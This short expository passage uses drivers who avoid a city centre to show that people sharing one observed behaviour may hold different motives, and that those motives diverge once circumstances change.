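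A style has no name until someone observes the behaviour and names it. Drivers who take the highway to avoid the city centre may form a single style even if some want to save fuel and others are afraid of traffic. Copying them works equally well for both groups until they switch to electric cars and no longer need to save fuel. Then only the drivers who are afraid of traffic still have a reason to stay on the highway.
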